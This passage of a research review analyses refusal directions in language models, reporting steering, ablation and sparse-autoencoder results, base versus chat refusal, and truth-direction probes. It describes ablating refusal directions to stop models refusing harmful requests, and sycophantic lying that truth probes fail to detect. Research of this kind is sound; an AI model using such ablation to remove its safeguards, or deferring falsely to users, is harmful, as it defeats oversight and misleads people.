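| Perpendicular | 0 | 0.25 |

Spearman's correction for measurement error also works here. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the cosines between repeated estimates of each direction from separate prompts, then

$$c_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{c_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}} .$$

In the example, the formula correctly gives $0.5/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1$. With a shared harmless group, it gives $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, which is impossible for a cosine, because the formula assumes independent errors.

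Joad and colleagues report the repeated estimates needed for this correction. For each of the 11 sets, directions estimated from different random draws of 32 prompts had an average cosine between 0.97 and 0.99. Some of these draws must have overlapped, since the smallest set had only 47 refused prompts. In another test, on a much larger collection, the average cosine was 0.92. Correcting the average cosine of 0.55 gives about 0.56 using the estimates from the 11 sets and 0.60 using the one from the larger collection. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the difference between the directions.

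The source of the prompts matters more. A direction computed by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones in XSTest had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 with directions computed from the same comparison in the larger collection. Some of the angle between the directions for two "kinds" of refusal may therefore come from differences between datasets.

Campbell and Fiske's check for method factors gives mixed results. The safety set from CoCoNot, one of the four collections, has an average cosine of 0.85 with the four safety sets from SORRY-Bench, another collection, and 0.64 with CoCoNot's own four non-safety sets. In this comparison, the kind of refusal matters more than the source. But the same set's cosine is only 0.66 with WildGuardMix's safety set and 0.55 with XSTest's.

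Ten of the 11 sets also drew their harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. Anything peculiar to those prompts affects all ten differences of means, and using more prompts from the same source would not remove that effect.

### Steering changes the wording of refusals

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which the model had originally refused. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on the harmful prompts and 93% on the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen. The exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates close to their original 50%.

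Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared one-dimensional control knob. Researchers can expect part of this result whenever they score behavior with a single number. Refusal rates near 100% also hide differences between the directions, whose over-refusal rates in Gemma ranged from 38% to 82% at a moderate strength. Still, weaker directions seem to follow much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal when applied more strongly. The crime direction produced 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at moderate strength, and the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced 100% and 66% at a higher strength.

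The directions did change the reasons the models gave for refusing. For each direction, another language model classified the answers to 25 harmful prompts. Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal when the direction came from requests that treat the model as a person or from requests for abilities it lacks. With the direction from incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand in 76% of refusals. With safety directions, it mostly cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction from requests that treat the model as a person still produced mostly safety refusals.

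Since the sets also differ in subject matter, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions in Gemma. Turning safety prompts into requests for things the model cannot do raised refusals citing its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings changed the count by only 4 to 7, and two did not change it in the intended way. They conclude that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing, but only the first result is strong evidence for this.

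Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the wording of refusals more directly. They gave Gemma 2 9B ten prompts about itself, such as requests for its system prompt, and added a difference-of-means direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but safety terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The opposite intervention, adding a direction from prompts about the model to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

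Khindkar and Povarova fitted a classifier direction for each of these kinds of refusal, and the two directions were about 75° apart, a cosine of 0.25. They used the same neutral prompts for both, but the resulting shared error is unlikely to have caused the large angle, since it would tend to raise the cosine. The choice of estimator may have contributed, because the harmful-content classifier's direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with the difference of means from the same prompts.

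### Ablation transfers poorly between kinds of refusal

The directions look less interchangeable when researchers ablate them. Joad and colleagues removed each one in turn and tested the models on refused prompts of all kinds. The table shows the percentage that the models no longer refused:

| Prompts behind the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
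| Unsafe prompts from XSTest | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 59.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Treating the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| No definite answer | 2.6 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Missing abilities | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
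| "Mixed" direction | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Llama's figures are probably too high. According to an appendix, its test set consisted of 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama itself refused 203 of them. Llama may therefore have answered about a fifth of the prompts without any intervention, which would explain why even the least effective direction scored 14%.

A shared component could explain why steering works with almost any of the 11 directions while ablation does not. Suppose each direction combines a shared part with a specific part perpendicular to all the others, and every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.55. Steering along any of them pushes the activation along the shared part, but ablating one removes only 55% of the shared part, which may leave enough to trigger a refusal. Averaging all 11 directions largely cancels the specific parts, so ablating the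 average would remove 93% of the shared part.

The main table seems to confirm this, because Joad and colleagues describe the last row as a direction from prompts drawn evenly across all 11 sets. But their appendix attributes the same figures to other selections of prompts:

| Selection of refused prompts | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw from all 11 sets, average of five draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
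| Even draw, best of five | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Filtered draw from the sets, average of five draws | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Filtered draw, best of five | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Selected prompts from WildGuardMix alone | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The 87.1% for Qwen matches the result for a direction from a single collection, WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five filtered draws. Evenly sampled draws did much worse on average, and larger ones did even worse, averaging 27.0%, 29.6% and 43.3%. If the specific parts canceled out, more prompts should have helped. Picking the best of several draws by its test result also exaggerates how well a new draw would do.

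Even so, each model had at least one direction whose removal stopped most refusals in a varied test set. This is good evidence that many refusals depend on something in common, but much weaker evidence that different kinds share it equally, because safety prompts made up most of the test set. In Gemma, removing the direction that stopped 81.1% of refusals overall stopped 96.9% of safety refusals but only 40.6% of the others. The figures for safety and other refusals were 78.9% and 52.2% in Llama, and 92.4% and 75.7% in Qwen.

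The results in the tables also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In Qwen, ablating a direction derived from one set of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 12.5% of refusals, while ablating one from another set in the same collection stopped 87.1%. In Gemma the figures were 1.8% and 75.8%. These gaps are at least as large as most differences between kinds of refusal, so a poor result for a single-category direction doesn't show that the category has its own mechanism. The angle between two directions is also a poor guide to whether ablating them will have similar effects. Gemma's directions for crimes and CoCoNot safety concerns have a cosine of 0.89, but ablating the first stopped 14.1% of refusals and ablating the second only 0.4%.

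The directions labeled as safety in Joad and colleagues' main table do not fit their statement that removing the safety direction eliminates safety refusals in all three models while leaving other refusals largely intact. In Gemma, removing either the CoCoNot or the WildGuardMix safety direction had little effect on any kind of refusal. In Llama, removing either one stopped a larger share of non-safety refusals than of safety refusals, though prompts that Llama never refused may have distorted the comparison.

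Their statement fits a further test better, in which they removed one "safety-derived" direction and safety refusals fell more than others. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety set, and between 34% and 45% in the other sets. But it had originally refused all of these prompts, so the intervention also stopped more than half of the non-safety refusals rather than leaving them largely intact.

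### Shared and specialized features

To look for what the 11 directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature $j$, the autoencoder computes a strength from the activation $x$, and then reconstructs $x$ as a sum of feature directions:

$$f_j = \max(0,\; e_j^\top x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j .$$

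Here $e_j$ is the weighting used to detect the feature, $d_j$ is the direction it contributes to the activation, and $b_j$ and $b$ are constants. Some versions also set strengths below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while penalizing the number or strength of active features. Researchers then have to work out what each feature responds to.

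The dictionary for Gemma contained 16,384 features. For each of the 11 sets, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. They interpret this result as a shared core of refusal features plus a tail of features specific to certain topics or styles.

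The reported core is too large to be consistent with the paper's tables of pairwise overlaps. A feature in all 11 lists must be in the overlap between any two, so the core can be no larger than the smallest overlap, which is 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers. Even these overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61 features.

But the length of the lists may have created some of the overlap. According to Khindkar and Povarova, an autoencoder of this size for Gemma has only about 91 active features per token. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refused prompts, the rest of each list would be filled with features that showed no difference or were less active. Many of these might never be active, and a ranking program could select the same ones for every set. Repeating the comparison with much shorter lists, or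 only with features whose activity differs more than it would under shuffled labels, would show how much of the core is real.

Other results that don't rely on the long lists support some sharing. Adding a combination of a few refusal features increased refusal and over-refusal as much as adding the original directions did. Reconstructions of the 11 directions from their top features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

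The features are hard to name, however. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label them from the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 labeled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when the examples came from the crime set, but gave it a label about translating or transcribing attached media when they came from requests for abilities the model lacks. The feature may respond to something both sets have in common, or to several unrelated things.

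If the core is real, it resembles the general factor in a model with group factors, and the tail resembles the group factors. But the core would still consist of many features, so Thomson's bonds may be a closer comparison. The 11 directions could be similar because they combine overlapping sets of features, even if no single feature represents refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova found more specialized features. Removing the features most associated with harmful prompts from Gemma's activations lowered refusal of those prompts from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features associated with questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions to 35% and refusal of harmful prompts to 95%. Each test used between 10 and 20 prompts. According to a language model judge, the second intervention mostly turned formal refusals into deflections, not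 full answers, so it largely changed the wording, which agrees with the steering results.

### Matched refusals for ignorance and safety

Kinds of refusal are easier to compare when the prompts differ in little else. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 groups of four prompts. In each group, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a detail about a fictional person, and another makes a similar request that would be unsafe or violate someone's privacy. The other two prompts are controls, one for each request, with a small change that makes it answerable. The two refusal directions therefore do not share a set of harmless prompts.

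Son and colleagues tested three chat models and a further-trained version of each. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Choosing that layer somewhat overstates the similarity, but the figures suggest that the two kinds of refusal share a substantial component.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common line halfway between them. This adds no evidence of sharing, because it follows from the cosine $c$:

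$$\text{projection on the halfway line} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} .$$

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92, and one of 0.79 gives 0.95. Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

Son and colleagues then trained linear probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds share. The knowledge probes may have relied on signs that a person or document was fictional, which would not help with safety prompts. A misplaced threshold could also explain the low scores, since a probe can rank new prompts correctly and still put many of them on the wrong side of its threshold.

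### Harmfulness and refusal

In Arditi and colleagues' contrast set, harm and refusal varied together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by adding harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the markers that follow it. At the first position, prompts clustered by whether they were harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the second, they clustered by whether the model refused.

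Researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two.

Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. The models normally answer "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". If both directions represented harm, adding the refusal direction should have made "Certainly" more likely.

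A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online post about the study objected that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it does not show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

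The low cosine alone would be weaker evidence, because the directions come from different token positions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts in four small chat models, reading activations either at the last token or by taking the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. The two resulting directions were about 73° apart, although both came from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts. The second method can combine coordinates from different tokens into a vector that the model never computes at any one position, so the angle is hard to interpret as a difference between two concepts.

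Llorente-Saguer's other main result supports the idea that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. In versions of the models from which other researchers had removed the refusal direction, a probe for harmful intent had an AUROC within 0.003 of its value in the original chat models. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector based on that signal identified 75% of harmful prompts in persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, identified 17.8%.

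Even when harmfulness is separated from refusal, prompts don't all share one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues compared refused and answered prompts separately within the harmful and harmless groups, which kept harmfulness roughly constant. The two directions had an average cosine of only 0.28. The direction for harmless prompts was even less similar to the usual refusal direction, which is computed by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. Their cosine was about 0.10, and Spearman's correction for noise, using the reported reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.92, raises it only to 0.12.

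Maskey and colleagues also found that refused harmless prompts overlapped with answered prompts in activation space. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless prompts lie closer to refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. The studies used different models and prompts, which may matter because over-refusals can have different causes, such as a violent word or a misunderstood task. The layer may also matter. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones that tend to trigger refusal, and found that their activations were easiest to separate at an intermediate layer and became less separable in deeper ones.

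## How training can make refusal nearly one-dimensional

The examples that teach a model to refuse could give it a single refusal direction, because many of them open with the same few words. If this repetition pushes activations on very different harmful requests along one line, researchers who find that line have described the model correctly, but the line is a product of the training text. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) proposes this explanation and tests it on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers also released its intermediate training stages.

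### From a repeated opening to a shared direction

Training on a refusal raises the probability of each of its tokens. Labunets considers only the first token, $r$. The model computes the token probabilities $p_k$ from the scores $w_k^\top h$ (plus constants), where $h$ is the last layer's activation and $w_k$ is token $k$'s vector in the final matrix. The training loss is $-\log p_r$, and its gradient with respect to $h$ is

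$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r .$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favors moving $h$ toward $w_r$ and away from the average token vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If every refusal starts with "I", $w_r$ is the same for a request about weapons as for one about fraud. The gradients for all harmful prompts then point in similar directions, unless differences in the model's predictions outweigh this shared term.

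Training changes the model's parameters, however, and the activations change only as a result. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of how fast the activation on prompt $i$ changes with each parameter. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that prompt changes its activation by about

$$-\eta\, J_i J_i^\top g_i .$$

Because $J_i$ differs between prompts, similar gradients could still produce dissimilar changes, so Labunets measured the changes directly.

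### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and computes its stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the total squared length of the rows. The denominator, the squared largest singular value $\sigma_1^2$, is the part of that total along the direction that captures the most of it. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie on one line through the origin, and 10 if their squared length is split equally among ten perpendicular directions.

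For the first tokens of the training refusals, there is an exact formula. Let $E$ have one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 marking each refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. With $N$ refusals, the squared Frobenius norm is $N$. The matrix $E^\top E$ is diagonal and lists how often each token opens a refusal, so the squared largest singular value is the count of the commonest opening, $c_{\max}$. Therefore

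$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the commonest opening}} .$$

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. If 90 of 100 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$. If ten opening tokens are equally common, it is $1/0.1 = 10$. If 50 of the 100 refusals begin with "I" and the other 50 each begin with a different token, it is only $1/0.5 = 2$.

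The gradients can be much more concentrated than the openings because they also depend on the model's predictions. Suppose a model begins with "I" with probability 1, and the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. A refusal with another opening $r$ has the gradient $w_I - w_r$, so these gradients all share the term $w_I$. If there are $m$ equally common openings, including "I", the stable rank of the gradients is $2(m-1)/m$, which is below 2 for any $m$.

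Labunets saw a similar ceiling in OLMo 2. He paired 80 harmful prompts, which the model refuses with responses that begin with "I", with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 different openings. The stable rank of the last layer's gradients rose with the number of openings but soon leveled off. At layer 7 of 16, the stable rank was about 2.3 times as high as at the last layer.

In an idealized case where one invertible matrix $B$ converts every prompt's gradient at a later layer into its gradient at an earlier one, a theorem limits the change in stable rank between the layers to a factor of at most $\kappa(B)^2$, where $\kappa(B)$ is the ratio of $B$'s largest singular value to its smallest. Real transformers have a different matrix for each prompt, and Labunets acknowledges that the bound can become too loose to be useful over several layers.

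### Do training updates match the refusal direction?

Labunets took one small training step on each of 60 prompts from each of seven datasets, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the model after each step. Labunets then compared these changes with the refusal direction, computed as a difference of means. Steps toward a refusal moved activations toward the refusal side on average, while steps toward a compliant answer or random English words moved them the other way. At layer 7, the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions.

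The match is far better than chance but incomplete, since a cosine of 0.56 accounts for only 31% of the refusal direction's squared length. The remaining variation around the averages matched less well. At layer 7, the overlap depended more on the dataset than on whether the step was toward a refusal.

Labunets also subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful one and found that the stable rank of the differences was about 1 to 3, close to that of the training changes. But any group of prompts with a common topic or style would share a shift away from the harmless average, so a low value is not specific to refusal.

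A larger problem with treating this match as evidence of where the direction came from is that Labunets took the training steps on the finished chat model, which already had a refusal direction. Making that model more likely to open with "I" would probably move its activations along that direction, whatever had created it. A better test would start from the base model, before it had learned to refuse.

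### What varied openings change

Labunets next selected nine groups of 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses. The number of different openings in the dataset's refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the groups. Groups with more openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and later layers, and removing the refusal direction had somewhat less effect on them. But the model's own refusals to these prompts were much less varied than the dataset's. The model stayed the same throughout, so the prompts must have differed, perhaps in topic or style, and those differences could explain the result.

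A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets trained separate copies of the chat model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy was trained with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings, spread as evenly as possible over the questions. The formula gives stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for the first tokens. Labunets compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. In copies trained with more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference of means prevented fewer refusals.

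Labunets also followed two copies through training. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16. On 40 questions, those are drops of 22 and 15 refusals, so even with 16 openings, one direction accounted for many refusals when its effect was largest.

This is the best evidence in the study that the wording of refusals affects their geometry, because only the wording differed between the copies. But the result could also be due to how familiar the openings were. The chat model could already refuse, so training on familiar openings may have reused its existing refusal direction in a way that training on unfamiliar ones could not. Training a copy to start every refusal with the same unusual opening would separate the effect of variety from that of unfamiliarity.

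The experiments cover one small model, English prompts and artificial refusals of harmless questions. Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, so the results do not show how well the directions would work on new prompts. The derivation covers only supervised training on written refusals, while OLMo 2 later had preference training and reinforcement learning. Removing the refusal direction had a larger effect after those later stages, although the stable rank had hardly changed. Stable rank therefore does not fully explain how much a model's refusals depend on one direction.

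### Other effects of training on refusal

Uniform openings also affect which requests a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most responses in a public safety dataset combine a stock refusal sentence with an explanation. They trained four base models on versions with the stock sentence moved or removed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows how often the model answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones:

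| Training responses | Harmless questions answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% |
| Stock sentence alone | 48% |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 60% |
| Explanation alone | 71% |

The model answered at most 6% of harmful requests in all four cases. Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences teach models to rely on superficial cues, such as a violent word. This fits the idea that identical openings link many kinds of request to one response. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the stock sentence alone, the most uniform text, did not cause the most false refusals.

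The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by written reasoning about safety, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a different direction, and the one from training with reasoning differed most from the other two. In Llama and Qwen, the length of that direction relative to the activations grew gradually through the layers instead of peaking in the middle.

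Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as refusal spreading out, but a direction that is spread over many layers can still be a single direction at each one. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models also begin every response with the same marker, whether or not they refuse, so the first token no longer distinguishes a refusal from an answer. Whether the model refuses may therefore depend on computation after the position where researchers usually measure the direction.

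### Refusal before safety training

Base models refuse some harmful requests, which suggests that safety training does not create the refusal direction from nothing. Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models don't refuse, but in *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. They also report that the base models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the models were not simply refusing everything.

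In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction also affected refusal in the base model. Adding it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%, and ablating it nearly eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens a mechanism the base models already have.

The pretraining text of recent models may contain refusals written by ChatGPT, but the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short statements that it did not understand or could not help. A comment on the post reports that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13%.

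Ablating a single direction stopped Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, from refusing, but it did not stop LLaMA 1 itself. We would expect this if chat training concentrated refusal along one direction. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1's limited ability may explain the difference, since the model sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering it.

Evidence from OLMo suggests a larger role for training. Labunets found little refusal in the OLMo 2 1B base model and no difference-of-means direction that affected it, but found one that did after supervised training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the OLMo 3 7B base model's difference of means for harmful and harmless requests with the chat model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, though this was higher than the value of about 0.012 expected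 by chance. It was also higher than 0.070, the value below which 95% of random directions fell when matched to the variation in the activations.

Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99 for both models, so noise cannot explain the low cosine between the two models' directions. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the base model was not gradually approaching the chat model's direction either. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the refusal direction comes largely from the training after pretraining.

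### Whether these findings conflict

The studies used different models, but that does not fully explain the disagreement. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a very low cosine between the base and chat refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B, while directions for truthfulness stayed highly similar. They also tested whether base directions work in chat models, including the same Qwen and Gemma models that Kissane and colleagues had studied:

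| Chat model | Harmful requests refused | After ablating its own direction | After ablating the base direction | Harmless requests refused after adding its own direction | After adding the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that directions from base models transfer poorly to chat models. This is clearly true for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, ablating the base model's direction worked nearly as well as ablating the chat model's own.

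In Gemma, the chat direction works in the base model, but the base direction hardly works in the chat model. Both results are compatible with a shared refusal mechanism. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a harmful topic and the second triggers refusal. In the base model, harmful prompts shift activations by $(6, 1)$, and a value near 1 on the second coordinate is enough to cause a refusal. Chat training changes the shift at the measured position to $(0, 10)$, and the chat model refuses when the second coordinate exceeds 5.

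The cosine between these shifts is 0.16, close to the value in OLMo 3. Ablating the chat direction in the base model removes the second coordinate, which stops refusals. Ablating the base direction in the chat model leaves the trigger at 9.7, down from 10, so refusals continue. Adding the base shift to a harmless prompt in the chat model raises the trigger by only 1, too little to cause a refusal.

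A low cosine therefore doesn't show that training built a new mechanism, because the base model's difference of means may consist mostly of topic information. Successful transfer doesn't show that training only strengthened an old mechanism either, because in this example training also removed the topic from the difference of means and left refusal as the only component. The cosine of 0.155 alone can't establish whether OLMo 3 had a usable refusal mechanism before safety training, but adding its chat direction to the base model, and ablating it there, would help to decide.

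## Truth, sycophancy, persona and emergent misalignment

Researchers found more than one refusal direction once they varied the prompts and the search methods. They have also reported single directions for whether a statement is true, whether a model defers to its user and whether it has become broadly harmful. Later studies tested each one on broader data.

### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark computed the difference between a model's mean activations on true and false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". To test this direction on another topic, they added it to the model's activations while the model judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scored the effect as 0 if the model's judgment did not change and 1 if the model judged false statements true as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2 13B, the direction scored 0.77 at making false statements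 seem true and 0.90 at making true statements seem false.

These results show that the direction works on a new topic, but not that it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it classified true and false statements poorly on some datasets. The truth of the Spanish statements correlates with their probability as text at 0.95, so a direction for plausible text could have much the same effect as a direction for truth.

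Negation separates the two, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but sounds plausible. At one layer of LLaMA-2 13B, the line that separated true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the line that separated their negations. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures with two directions. One, $g$, tracks truth in general. The other, $q$, tracks truth in affirmative statements but reverses in negated ones. If $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and -1 for negated ones, their proposal amounts to

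$$x \approx \mu + \tau g + \tau p\, q .$$

The difference of means is then $2(g+q)$ for affirmative statements and $2(g-q)$ for negated ones. If $g$ and $q$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2}.$$

The cosine is negative where $q$ is longer, zero where the two are equally long, and positive where $g$ is longer.

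In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found all three cases in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $q$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $g$ for about 10%. If these shares stand for squared lengths, the cosine is about -0.6. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements did rank negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers $g$ dominated, and the same probe worked on both kinds of statement.

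Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional result describes a transition inside the model. For simple facts, the wider data revealed a second dimension in the early layers but something close to a single direction in later ones. Marks and Tegmark found a similar effect of model size. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated along opposite directions in the 13B model but along a common direction in the 70B model.

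Adding negations can also improve the contrast set. If affirmative and negated statements are equally common among both the true and the false examples, $q$ cancels out of the difference of means. In LLaMA-2 13B, adding negations to the city statements raised one intervention score from 0.77 to 0.85 and the other from 0.90 to 0.97.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training might produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks truth can better predict the text that follows. The paper's one-layer transformer first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line.

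### Harder statements and deliberate falsehoods

The truth direction generalizes less well when the model has to compute something. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. The model can judge the two-city claims by checking each city, so that task may not involve counting. Probes trained on one-operation arithmetic also did much worse on problems with two or three operations.

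The probes also changed when the prompt asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting the statement. For simple facts, the probe directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers.

Researchers disagree about whether training on several tasks solves this problem. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes on seven datasets and found that their directions were largely perpendicular. It also reports that training on a mixture of tasks did not make the probes generalize. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a mixture. It used Llama 3.3 70B and statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one of these five types worked well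 on the others.

The same probes scored close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0 on the second kind, since the labels were reversed. The score of about 0.55 suggests the instruction also disrupted the literal-truth signal.

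A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a joint probe can succeed even if the domains share no truth direction. Suppose true and false statements differ only along the first axis in one domain and only along the second in another. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ separates them in both domains, although the model has no general representation of truth.

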